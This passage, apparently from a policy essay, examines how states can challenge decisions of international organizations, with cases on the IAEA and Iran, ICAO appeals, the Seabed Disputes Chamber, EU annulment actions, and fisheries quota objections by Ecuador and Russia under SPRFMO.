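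Iran's main protection is the Russian and Chinese veto in the Security Council. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act because both countries oppose the Board's decision. In a *Joint Statement* (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026), Russia, China and Iran also rejected the return of the old UN sanctions, which Britain, France and Germany had triggered in 2025. Most small states could not count on a permanent member's veto, so if the Board reported one of them to the Council, it would have neither that protection nor an independent review of the finding.

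### The challenge to the state-level concept

Members had more success when they challenged the Agency's general methods. Inspectors had traditionally applied much the same criteria to similar facilities everywhere. Under the "state-level concept", the secretariat looks at a country as a whole and plans its inspections around the ways that country could make a bomb. It can use satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. The approach saves effort, but two countries with identical reactors may get different inspections.

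At the General Conference in 2012, Russia led a challenge to the concept, and countries such as Argentina and Brazil also had doubts. They asked what authority the secretariat had for the change, and worried that political judgments or foreign intelligence would decide which countries it inspected most. The Conference asked the secretariat to report to the Board. It did so in 2013, but many members were not satisfied, so the secretariat met with them several times and issued a much longer document in August 2014.

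In that document, the secretariat confirmed that the concept gave the Agency no new rights and imposed no new duties on states. It listed the objective factors, such as nuclear facilities and record of cooperation, that it would use to distinguish between countries, and explained how it would evaluate outside information. The General Conference welcomed these clarifications in September 2014.

The secretariat kept the concept, but members got written limits on its use. They did this without a judge, which suggests that political pressure can sometimes be an effective way to contest an agency's decisions. But the critics had advantages. Any state under safeguards could be affected, so they had many potential allies, and one of them was Russia. The Agency was also in no hurry, because it was not accusing anyone. A state facing a non-compliance finding usually has none of these advantages. It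 can quote what the secretariat promised in 2014 about outside information, but it still has to ask the Board to enforce the promise.

### Would arbitration give a violator time?

The best defence of the exclusion is that a state building a bomb could use arbitration to stall, challenging the finding and arguing over documents while it kept working. Iran's stockpile makes this a serious worry. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has warned that the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Iran could enrich it from 60 percent to weapons grade in weeks, and few arbitrations finish that fast.

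But a challenge does not have to delay action. Paragraph 18 of the model agreement lets the Board call for "essential and urgent" action even when a dispute procedure is under way. The negotiators could have dealt with delay the same way for paragraph 19 findings, by letting arbitrators review them while the state still had to admit inspectors and the Board could still go to the Security Council.

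The Iran case also shows that the Board does not always need to hurry. It made its finding in June 2025 and reported it fifteen months later. According to the UK government's statement, the Board put off the report at its meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 to give Iran another chance. Under the model's time limits, a tribunal could have been in place within about three months of a request and might well have finished before the Board sent its report.

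A defender of the exclusion could reply that the Board chose to wait and could have stopped waiting at any time, whereas an arbitration would have its own timetable. Even if the arbitration suspended nothing, governments that did not want to impose sanctions could say they were waiting for the result. The Board also has no police force, so a violator could ignore an urgent demand under paragraph 18, as Iran ignored several.

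That reply has some force, but it is not enough to justify the exclusion. Governments that do not want to act already have plenty of excuses, and a violator that ignores the Board's demands will do so with or without a tribunal. The danger of delay is a good reason to deny interim relief in these cases and to set a short deadline for the ruling, but it is a weak reason to deny a state any ruling.

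A harder problem is that the arbitrators could get it wrong. If they cleared a state that was secretly building a bomb, the mistake could be catastrophic, and the Security Council would find it harder to act. A wrongful finding by the Board can also do great harm, by leading to sanctions or providing an excuse for war, but governments may reasonably fear the bomb more. Three lawyers who meet for a few months are also poorly placed to second-guess inspectors who have studied a country for years.

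A narrower review would reduce this risk. Arbitrators could leave the technical judgment to the Agency and ask whether the state had seen the main claims against it and had a fair chance to answer them, and whether the Board had considered its reply. If the answer to any of these questions was no, they could send the finding back to the Board, which could correct the procedure and make the same finding. Inspections would continue in the meantime.

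Iran might have gained little from such a review, since it had years to explain the uranium particles. A small state with incomplete records and no powerful allies could gain much more. It would still need to see enough of the evidence to answer the accusation, and governments that supply intelligence to the Agency may refuse to let the state see any of it.

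## Which international courts will hear a state's complaint against an organization?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) cannot hear a state's case against the IAEA or any other organization, because Article 34 of its Statute allows only states to be parties to contentious cases (lawsuits that end in a binding judgment). The same rule bars individuals. *The Individual in the Law of the International Court of Justice* (Suedi, 2025) quotes the standard reply to their almost daily applications: "only States may be parties in cases before the Court".

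The rule dates from 1920, when there were few international organizations to sue. Changing it would take an amendment to the Statute, which needs the approval of two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Smaller states therefore cannot open the Court to such cases unless all five agree.

A government can instead sue another member for its part in an organization's decision, if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Macedonia did this after Greece objected to its joining NATO in 2008 because of a dispute over Macedonia's name. In 2011 the judges found, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken a promise not to block Macedonia's entry into international organizations. But NATO was not a party to the case, so the ruling did not bind it. Macedonia joined only in 2020, after changing its name to North Macedonia. Libya had earlier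 tried a similar approach in the Lockerbie cases, suing the United States and Britain in a dispute that led the Security Council to impose sanctions.

Treaties provide four better ways round the rule.

### Asking the Court for advice

Besides deciding cases, the ICJ gives advisory opinions on legal questions. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can ask for one, and so can other UN organs and agencies that the General Assembly has authorized. A state cannot request an opinion itself, so it has to persuade the organization it is complaining about to request one, as Liberia did in 1959.

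The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had to elect a Maritime Safety Committee at its first Assembly. The committee would consider matters such as how to build ships and prevent collisions. IMCO's founding convention reserved at least eight of the committee's fourteen seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". On the Secretary-General's list of members by registered tonnage, Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth.

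Both countries owed their rank to foreign shipowners, who registered vessels there to save on taxes and avoid stricter rules. The British delegate argued that a nation counted as ship-owning only if its ships really belonged to it, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety. The United States, whose companies owned many of the ships, replied that the convention called for the largest fleets and that these two countries' fleets made up 15 percent of the world's active tonnage. The Assembly voted on one country at a time. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and elected the countries ranked ninth and tenth.

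Liberia then proposed asking the Court whether this was legal, and the Assembly agreed, even though it had just voted against Liberia. American support probably helped. IMCO was also a new organization, and its members may not have wanted a safety committee whose legality was in doubt.

In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice concluded that any of the eight largest ship-owning countries had "an important interest in maritime safety" for that reason alone. Several governments had argued that the Assembly was free to decide which countries had such an interest and which really owned ships. The judges replied that this would make most of the article on the committee's membership pointless, because the Assembly could then exclude any country, whatever the size of its fleet.

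The International Court of Justice also held that registered tonnage was the right measure, partly because IMCO used it for other purposes. The same Assembly had based members' dues mainly on registered tonnage, so Liberia would have paid dues as one of the largest ship-owning nations without getting a committee seat as one. The court concluded by nine votes to five that the committee did not comply with the convention. One dissenting judge thought that an election implies a choice, and that no legal test could measure a country's interest in safety.

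IMCO followed the opinion, though it did not have to. The Assembly dissolved the committee in April 1961 and set up a new one following the Court's reading of the convention, according to IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961). It also confirmed everything the old committee had done, so the ruling did not disrupt any safety work. Liberia got a seat on the new committee, but Panama did not, probably because other members' fleets had overtaken its own by then.

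The member states later amended the treaty. Under the amendment, which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints in its collection of treaties, the Assembly elects eight members from among the ten largest shipowning states. This gave the Assembly some of the choice that the Court had said it lacked. The states made the change openly, as a legislature would after a court ruling it disliked.

Liberia succeeded only because the majority that had wronged it agreed to ask the Court for an opinion. If the Assembly had refused, Liberia would have had no other way to get one. Some treaties make advisory opinions binding, but states still cannot request them on their own. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, for example, both sides must accept the Court's opinion as decisive in a dispute between the UN and a member, but only a UN body can request it.

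### Appealing from the ICAO Council

The party rule is not an obstacle when an organization has ruled on a dispute between two states. The losing state can appeal to the ICJ against the winning state, and the ICJ can overturn the organization's decision even though the organization is not a party to the case.

According to *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025), the Chicago Convention of 1944 is the only treaty in force that gives the Court this role. The convention governs civil aviation and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Article 84, ICAO's Council decides disputes about the convention that states cannot settle by negotiation. The Council's members are governments (36 at the time of the two cases below), and none may vote on its own dispute. The IAEA Board has no such rule, so the United States could vote on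 Iran while fighting it. Either side can appeal the Council's decision to the ICJ, whose judgment is final. Under Article 86, an appeal normally suspends the decision until the Court has ruled.

In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and closed their airspace to Qatari-registered aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization that October. The four states argued that the Council had no jurisdiction because the real dispute was about terrorism, not aviation. The Council rejected this argument in June 2018, and the four states appealed.

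The ICJ ruled for Qatar in July 2020, in two judgments, one for each aviation treaty Qatar had relied on. The judges held that a disagreement about aviation is still about aviation when it is part of a wider political quarrel. This matters to smaller states because a powerful neighbour can nearly always describe a dispute as political.

The four states had also complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without discussing the case or giving reasons. The judges saw no need to decide whether this was improper, because the Council had jurisdiction in any case, but they did say that having the Council's reasons would help them in future appeals. Their approach makes sense for a purely legal question, which a court can answer for itself, but much less sense for a disputed finding of fact, where an unfair procedure could have led the Council to the wrong answer.

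Qatar's victory only allowed the Council to hear its complaint. The appeal had delayed the case for two years, and the four states reopened their airspace in January 2021, before the Council had decided whether closing it was legal. Qatar had received quicker help in 2017, when ICAO coordinated temporary flight routes over international waters.

Russia has brought the first appeal about the substance of a dispute. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands complained to the ICAO Council that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia stopped taking part before the proceedings ended. The Council ruled against Russia in May 2025, which ICAO (2025) described as the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute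 between members. The Council issued its written decision on 30 June, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and Russia appealed on 18 September.

Russia argues that the convention does not apply to armed conflict and that investigators ignored its evidence, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Its foreign ministry said in November 2026 that the appeal had nine grounds, that the Council's decision was frozen and that the case had moved on to the merits, according to the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The ministry also called the Council politically biased and under Western control. The opposing states point out in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) that the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible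 in 2025.

Russia is not a smaller state, but its appeal will affect every later one because the judges will have to settle how closely they check the Council's work. The Council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and a joint investigation team from five countries, so the Netherlands was both a party to the case and a source of the evidence. Foysal expects the judges to re-examine the law and the facts, but thinks they should give some weight to the Council's assessment of the evidence, because otherwise states would treat the Council's proceedings as a "warm-up exercise" for the real case in The Hague.

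That is a reasonable concern, but too much deference would be risky for smaller states. Russia has its own investigators and chose not to take part. If an opponent's experts accused a poor country of shooting down an aircraft, that country might be unable to produce a rival report and would need judges willing to question the experts' report.

Article 84 also covers only disagreements between states. In 2015 ICAO's auditors reported serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding new flights. Thailand might have brought a case against those two countries over the restrictions, but it could not have brought one against ICAO, even if it had thought the auditors were wrong.

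### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

Both member states and mining companies can sue the International Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where NORI brought its case. Under Article 187 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a state can claim that the Authority has broken the convention's seabed rules or its own regulations, exceeded its jurisdiction or misused a power. The state does not need permission from the Authority or other members. The Chamber's decisions are binding, and member states must enforce them as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

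Under Article 189, the judges cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion within the rules. They cannot strike down the Authority's regulations or rule on whether these are consistent with the convention. They can only decide whether applying a regulation in a particular case would conflict with the parties' obligations.

Suppose the Authority rejects a mining plan from a company sponsored by Nauru. If its Council thinks the plan would do too much damage to the seabed, Nauru cannot ask the Chamber to weigh the damage differently. But if the Council never looked at the plan, or rejected it to punish Nauru for its vote on something else, Nauru has a case. The hard cases are in between, because an organization that wants to punish a member can usually find a technical reason for its decision. Nauru would have to prove the real motive, and most of the evidence would be in the Authority's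 files.

The limit is reasonable because the court's eleven judges are lawyers without expertise in deep-sea ecology, and states might not have accepted a court that could rewrite mining policy. The ban on striking down regulations is harder to defend, because each state harmed by an unlawful regulation has to bring its own case when one ruling could have settled the matter for all of them.

No state had sued the Authority by the time NORI did, but Nauru had already made good use of the Chamber in another way. In 2010, Nauru was planning to sponsor NORI's exploration and worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. It proposed that the Authority's Council ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on what sponsoring states are liable for, and the Council agreed.

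The judges replied unanimously in February 2011 that a sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and take reasonable care that its company obeys the rules. A state that does so does not have to pay for damage just because its company caused it. The judges refused to set a lower standard for developing countries because companies might then look for sponsors "of convenience", as shipowners had looked for flags of convenience. With the risk now clearer, Nauru went ahead, and NORI signed its exploration contract that July.

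This opinion, like Liberia's, needed the organization's consent. But the convention also lets a quarter of the Authority's members, 43 of 170, require an opinion. If they ask in writing whether a proposal before the Assembly is consistent with the convention, the Assembly must put the question to the Chamber and postpone its vote until the Chamber answers. Small states could gather 43 signatures without any large power's support, and they would have the answer before the decision, whereas Liberia got its almost seventeen months after the vote.

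### Annulment in the European Union

EU member states have the strongest rights of this kind. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any of them can challenge a binding act of the EU's institutions, including legislation, in the EU's courts. The state has two months to file, and it does not have to show that the act harms it, though a private company usually must. The courts can annul the act, which makes it void, on the grounds that the institution had no power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law in some other way or misused its powers.

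Lithuania won such a case against an EU trucking rule. The rule, adopted in July 2020, required trucks working abroad to return to their company's home country at least every eight weeks. Western governments wanted to stop haulage companies from registering in cheaper countries where they did little business. Lithuania, whose companies carry a lot of freight in western Europe, objected that the rule would send empty trucks across the continent. After it was outvoted, Lithuania challenged the rule at the Court of Justice, as did six other states, including Malta and Cyprus.

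In October 2024 the judges annulled the rule because the European Parliament and the Council, the EU body in which governments vote on laws, could not show that they had enough information about its effects when they adopted it. The judges did not say that it was a bad policy. They upheld most of the other new haulage rules the seven states had challenged. Companies had been following the truck rule since February 2022, more than two and a half years before the judgment.

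In September 2015 the Council of the EU decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Slovakia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against the decision, and Slovakia and Hungary sued in the EU's Court of Justice and lost. Slovakia argued that the EU's leaders had agreed that June to decide by consensus how to share out asylum seekers, so the Council could not do it by majority vote. It also argued that the scheme would not work.

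The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in September 2017. It held that a statement by the leaders could not change the voting rules in the treaties, and that it would overturn a political choice of this kind only if the choice was plainly unsuitable on the information available at the time. The scheme expired less than three weeks later, so even a victory would have been of little use to Slovakia.

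The EU's judges therefore also respect discretion, although no article forbids them to review it. In Lithuania's case they checked a discretionary decision without making it themselves, by asking whether the institutions had the facts they needed. Judges could apply the same test to an inspection agency or a mining authority without being experts on reactors or the ocean floor.

Once the rule was void, police in France or Germany could no longer enforce it, so Lithuania also did not need anyone to comply in the way that Antigua needed the United States to. This is a large advantage for a country that cannot retaliate. It depends on national authorities treating EU law as binding on them, and no other large organization's members have agreed to treat its law that way. The same court heard the Kadi case, about a man whose assets the EU had frozen because the UN had put him on a sanctions list.

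### Access and binding force

| Route | Who can start it | What the judges can do | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ advisory opinion | The organization, usually by majority vote | Answer a legal question | No, unless a treaty makes it so |
| Appeal from the ICAO Council | Either state in the dispute | Uphold or reverse the Council's decision | Yes |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | Any member state | Rule on the Authority's acts and order a remedy, but not annul its regulations | Yes |
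| EU annulment action | Any member state | Annul the act, including legislation | Yes |

A state can start any of the three binding routes by itself. The founding treaty provides for both the binding ruling and the right to seek it, and states willing to accept binding rulings against their organization have generally been willing to let each member ask for one. An advisory opinion is not binding and a state cannot request one by itself, but the procedure covers far more organizations. In Liberia's case, IMCO followed an opinion that did not bind it, but its largest member was on Liberia's side, so the case does not show that an organization would comply if its largest members objected.

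The routes also differ in whether the contested decision stays in force during the case. An appeal automatically suspends a decision of the ICAO Council, which protects a state that the Council has wrongly condemned but also gives a guilty one several years of delay. Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber and the EU's courts, the decision stays in force unless the judges order otherwise. This seems the better rule for an agency that deals with urgent dangers, because a judge can weigh the harm of delaying a decision against the harm of enforcing it.

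All these courts have some protection against losing their judges to blocked appointments, as the WTO's Appellate Body did. EU governments appoint judges to the Court of Justice by common accord, so any one government could block an appointment, as the United States did at the WTO. But an EU judge normally stays in office until a successor takes over, as do judges at the ICJ and at the Law of the Sea Tribunal, from which the Seabed Chamber draws its members. If the WTO's founders had adopted this rule, the United States would have found it much harder to empty the Appellate Body.

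### What the International Law Commission recommends

Most organizations offer their members none of the three binding routes. Lawyers have long known about this gap. In 2002, a working group of the International Law Commission mentioned a "widely perceived need" for better methods, according to Wood's 2016 proposal, *The Settlement of International Disputes to Which International Organizations Are Parties*. In May 2026, the Commission adopted draft guidelines on first reading, including a part on disputes between organizations and states that its members had negotiated two years earlier.

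Okowa (2024) describes in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* how the drafters weakened this part. August Reinisch, the law professor in charge of the topic, had proposed that arbitration and courts "should be made available and more widely used" for such disputes. Some members objected that organizations and states were free to choose how to settle their disputes and evidently preferred other means. These members also feared that governments would read the sentence as a call for compulsory arbitration. A few thought that going before a tribunal could worsen an imbalance between the parties.

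The compromise was that means of settlement, "including arbitration and judicial settlement, as appropriate", should be "more widely accessible". The drafters agreed that these means were hard to access, not unavailable, since an organization and a state can always agree to arbitrate. Some linked accessibility to practical obstacles such as cost and lack of staff.

For many smaller states, the obstacle is the lack of a tribunal that can hear their complaint, rather than the cost of lawyers. Arbitration requires the organization's consent, and an organization that expects to lose has little reason to give it. Cheaper lawyers would have helped Bangladesh at the WTO, where it already had the right to bring a case, but they would not help a government that wants a tribunal to review an IAEA finding under paragraph 19, because the safeguards agreement rules that out.

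The drafters were firmer about how an existing tribunal should operate. Arbitration and judicial settlement "shall" meet the requirements of independence, impartiality and due process, and Okowa explains that they chose "shall" because this was already a legal obligation. In 2026, according to Fife, some members wanted to replace "shall" with "should" throughout, since guidelines are only recommendations, but the drafters kept it. The requirement does not apply to negotiation, so an organization that offers its members only talks with its own officials would comply with the one guideline in this part that uses mandatory language.

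## Can a state object to a decision and have the objection reviewed?

Many fisheries organizations, whose members vote on catch limits, have objection procedures that let a member exempt itself from a decision without going to court. Governments that would never let a majority control their fishing fleets may still join, because they can opt out of any decision that hurts them too much.

### The trouble with a bare opt-out

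In 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) limited the catch of Greenland halibut to 27,000 tonnes and gave the European Union 3,400 of them. The EU objected, as the treaty allowed, and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If every fleet had caught its full quota, the total would have exceeded the limit by more than half. Canada seized a Spanish trawler that March, and the two sides then negotiated a new division of the fish.

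The EU's objection changed only its own legal obligations, but Canadian boats were fishing the same stock. The other members had to catch less, watch the stock shrink or object as well. If enough of them objected, there would be no limit left. A bare right to object therefore protects a state from the majority by giving it power over the others who depend on the common rule. It also favours large states, since other members have little reason to worry about an objection from a country with only a few boats.

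NAFO later added a review panel. But in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of Parliament understood the new rules to mean that an objecting state that disagreed with the outcome could still "continue to fish unilaterally", and that the next step would be an international tribunal.

### The South Pacific procedure

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) has a stricter procedure. It manages fishing on the high seas between Australia and South America. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, three-quarters of those voting can adopt a rule.

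Under the founding treaty, published by SPRFMO (2023), a member has 60 days to object after the secretariat notifies it of a decision. It can object only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or is inconsistent with the treaty or the law of the sea. The member must also adopt alternative measures that are "equivalent in effect" to the decision and start on the same date. For example, a state that objected to a ban on one kind of net might close some of its fishing grounds instead, if that would spare as many fish.

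Three fisheries experts review the objection. The objector appoints one, and the chairperson of SPRFMO's Commission, where the members vote, appoints another. The objector and the chairperson then agree on a third, who chairs the panel. If they cannot agree, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which helps to run arbitrations from The Hague, normally chooses, so neither side can block a review by refusing to agree. The panel must hold a hearing within 30 days of its formation and report within 45. Any member may argue before it. The objector normally pays 70 percent of the costs, which is a heavier burden for Ecuador than for China.

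| What the panel finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, and the alternative is equivalent | The alternative replaces the decision for the objector |
| Discrimination, but the alternative is not equivalent as it stands | The objector has 60 days to adopt the panel's version or start dispute settlement, and can first ask for a special meeting of the members |
| Inconsistency with the treaty or the law of the sea | The members must meet and reconsider the decision |
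| Neither, and the alternative is not equivalent | The objector has 45 days to carry out the decision or start dispute settlement |
| Neither, but the alternative is equivalent | The alternative binds the objector until the members consider it at their next meeting |

This procedure still has a loophole, because a state that loses its objection can go on to the treaty's binding dispute settlement, and the decision does not bind it until that case ends. Catch limits usually last a year, so a state that pursues the case could fish for the whole season without being bound by the limit it disputes.

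### Ecuador's jack mackerel

Jack mackerel was once the largest fish stock in the South Pacific. Catches peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and by 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 3 percent of its unfished level. SPRFMO began limiting the catch in 2013. The stock had nearly recovered by 2018, when Ecuador objected to its share of the catch, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018).

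Ecuador had no record of fishing jack mackerel on the high seas. It received its first quota, 1,100 tonnes, in 2015 and transferred all of it to Chile, as it did with each quota over the next three years. In January 2017 the members agreed on quota percentages that would last until 2021. Ecuador did not attend, because it was still dealing with the previous year's earthquake. Its letter asking for 5,690 tonnes arrived on the third day of the five-day meeting, and the members gave it 1,179. Peru and Korea also asked for more that week and got larger increases than the standard formula would have given them.

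At the 2018 meeting, Ecuador asked for 6,500 tonnes, which it said was the least that would make a single used fishing vessel profitable. The members voted 13 to 1 to keep the percentages. Out of 517,582 tonnes, Ecuador got 1,377 and Chile got 371,887. Ecuador objected on 28 March.

Ecuador argued that the members had divided the fish by historical catch alone, which shuts out countries that have been too poor to build a fleet. Under the treaty, members must consider the interests of developing states and coastal states, and Ecuador is both. It added that if its quota grew with the total catch, expected to rise around 17 percent a year, it would take about 25 years to reach 6,500 tonnes. This was an exaggeration, because compound growth at that rate would get it there in about ten years.

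Chile replied that a country with no historical catch could only have received a quota because of its other claims, such as being a developing coastal state. It thought counting this status again would be unfair to the other members, many of which were also developing countries.

For its alternative measure, Ecuador gave itself 6,500 tonnes and said the extra 5,123 could come from a "reserve". Scientists had advised a limit of 576,000 tonnes for the whole stock, and the members had shared out only 517,582, which left 58,418. No other member would lose quota, and the total would stay within the scientists' limit. The other members who argued the point said there was no reserve. SPRFMO can apply its quotas in a country's coastal waters only if that country consents, and only Chile had consented. The remaining 58,418 tonnes were for fish that Peru and Ecuador might catch in their own waters.

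The panel reported on 5 June, 41 days after it formed. Peru and Chile had argued that Ecuador was a year too late, because its real complaint was about the percentages from 2017. The panel disagreed, because the members had considered and rejected Ecuador's proposal in 2018, and Ecuador could object to that rejection. It ruled against Ecuador on everything else.

The panel held that the members had wide discretion in dividing the catch, and that a state needed compelling evidence to show they had exceeded it. Ecuador's own quota was evidence that historical catch had not been the only criterion. The panel also found nothing unfair in the procedure, since the members had considered Ecuador's requests even though these came late. It said a tiny quota might become discriminatory if it stayed tiny for long enough, but "that point has not yet been reached". The alternative measure was not equivalent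 because it would raise the high-seas catch at the expense of the catch in coastal waters, where the members had no binding limit to stop the total from rising.

The panel was right to leave the members some discretion, because the treaty lists ten criteria for dividing the catch and does not rank them. But the panel's reasoning lets the members defend themselves with a token quota. They had given Ecuador about a quarter of one percent of the catch, which Ecuador said was too little to run one boat, and the panel took this as proof that they had considered Ecuador's interests.

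The experts did suggest ways to help Ecuador, such as giving members with very small quotas first refusal when others transferred theirs. Several members also said at the hearing that they could accommodate Ecuador if it brought them a good proposal in time.

Two years later, in 2020, Ecuador let SPRFMO's jack mackerel rules apply in its own waters, and its share of the quota rose from 0.2391 to 1.2638 percent, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023). That came to about 8,600 tonnes, though the new quota covered its coastal waters as well as the high seas. No other member's percentage fell. The 2019 and 2020 figures show that the increase came entirely from the tonnage set aside for coastal waters, which Ecuador had called a reserve. The objection may have helped by putting Ecuador's case on record, but the panel had ordered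 nothing, and Ecuador had to accept the common rules in its own waters in return for the larger quota.

The larger quota did not lead to much fishing. In 2022 Ecuador had 11,374 tonnes, transferred all but 200 of them and caught 5 tonnes. This casts some doubt on its claim that only the size of its quota had kept it from fishing. It may have found the quota more useful to transfer than to fish.

### Russia's better luck

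Russia objected to its jack mackerel quota in 2023 and did better. After five days of talks, the members had voted 13 to 3 to divide the catch by new percentages for ten years. They raised Chile's share, gave quotas to three newcomers and cut everyone else's share by about 8 percent. Russia's quota still grew from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes because the total catch was rising. Russia instead set itself a limit of 35,452 tonnes.

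The panel found that the treaty did not forbid cutting a member's share without its consent. It also found that Russia had not shown the cut itself was discriminatory, since the same percentage applied to every member whose share fell. But the panel thought that five days was a short time to settle ten years of quotas, and that the members had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and others in its position. It called this unjustifiable procedural discrimination and recommended a limit of 33,974 tonnes for Russia, 1,325 more than the members had given it.

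This is hard to reconcile with Ecuador's case. The members had also settled the 2017 percentages at a five-day meeting, which Ecuador did not attend. The best explanation is that Ecuador did not object to that decision at the time and made its requests late, whereas Russia had argued its position throughout the talks. A rule that rewards early and persistent argument will tend to favour governments that can send a full delegation to every meeting. SPRFMO's *Article 17* lists only three objections. Russia made the two that succeeded, in 2013 and 2023, and Ecuador made the one that failed. Three cases are too few to show a bias, but they are not encouraging for small states.

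Russia's case also shows that the equivalence test is awkward to apply to quotas. The members' quotas already added up to the limit, so any extra fish for Russia could push the total catch over it. The panel accepted this risk because Russia often left part of its quota uncaught. Comparing two different safety rules for AI systems would be harder, because they have no common unit like tonnes of fish.

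### Croatia appeals to the other members

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. It set each country's allowance as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so a higher base-year figure meant a larger allowance. Croatia emitted 31.7 million tonnes in 1990, but it was then part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in the other republics, whose emissions did not count as Croatian. In 2006 the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the Protocol's parent treaty, allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year figure. Its Kyoto target was 95 percent of that figure for each year from 2008 to 2012, so the addition would have raised its total allowance by about 16.6 million tonnes.

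In November 2009 the Protocol's Enforcement Branch, a ten-member body that ruled on compliance, decided that Croatia could not use the addition. The 2006 decision was about commitments under the convention, and the branch found nothing in the Protocol that extended it. Croatia lost its right to take part in the Protocol's carbon markets and had until 2 March 2010 to submit a plan for correcting its figures, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on reinstatement*.

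Croatia's best argument was about equal treatment. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) points out that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had received flexibility under the same article of the convention, and nobody had stopped them from using it under the Protocol. Their cases differed slightly from Croatia's, because they had chosen a different base year while Croatia had added tonnes to its 1990 emissions figure. Somebody should have decided whether that difference mattered. The branch said equal treatment was outside its mandate and recommended that Croatia take the issue to the meeting of the Protocol's parties.

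The same meeting also heard appeals, but only from a state that claimed the branch had denied it due process (a fair procedure), not merely that the branch had made a mistake about the law. Croatia appealed in January 2010, claiming a denial of due process, although much of its appeal argued that the branch had misread the treaties. To win, it needed the votes of three-quarters of the governments present and voting. They could only send the matter back to the branch, and the branch's decision stood in the meantime.

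The governments discussed the appeal at their meeting in late 2010 but did not finish, so they put it on the agenda for the following year. Croatia withdrew the appeal before they met again, in a letter that reached the secretariat in August 2011, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). The appeal had gone almost nineteen months without a ruling, and IISD (2011), which reports on environmental negotiations, noted that Croatia was still ineligible for the carbon markets. To regain eligibility, Croatia dropped its disagreement with the experts who had reviewed its figures, according to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*.

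### Experts or fellow members?

Ecuador needed to persuade two of the three panel members, who had to answer within 45 days and give reasons. Croatia's appeal needed the support of three-quarters of the governments that voted, and it would fail if they did nothing. Governments also have their own interests in such a case. One that had struggled to meet its Kyoto target might resent a larger allowance for Croatia, or hope to ask for the same thing later. Chile and Peru also had interests in Ecuador's case, but they had to argue them before the panel and could not vote on the result.

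The two systems also differed in who was harmed by delay. A SPRFMO decision does not bind the objector during the review, so the other members have good reason to want a quick answer. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the decision stayed in force, so only Croatia suffered from the wait.

The Kyoto rule can reasonably be defended. Members of the Enforcement Branch served as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments, and the high voting threshold stopped governments from overturning their findings to protect an ally. If a simple majority had been enough, a large state with many allies might have escaped a finding that a small one could not. But a second group of experts could have heard the appeal without that risk, and Croatia would at least have received an answer.

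Other member states can do some things that experts cannot. The Protocol's parties could have settled Croatia's problem by agreeing to recognize the 2006 decision, but the branch thought it had no power to do so. The other members gave Ecuador its larger quota two years after the experts had turned it down.

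## Who reviews bodies that act in the name of urgent security?

Ecuador could wait two years for more fish, but governments that act against terrorism or secret weapons often say they cannot wait for a judge. They also often say they cannot show a judge their evidence without exposing the people who supplied it. Both reasons are sometimes true, but they are also convenient for a government that does not want its work checked.

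The UN Security Council has the strongest powers of this kind. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions when it finds a threat to peace, and all UN members must carry them out. It also receives the IAEA Board's findings of non-compliance. No treaty expressly lets a court review the Council's decisions. Libya came closest to getting a ruling on whether the International Court of Justice could do so anyway.

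### Libya's case over Lockerbie

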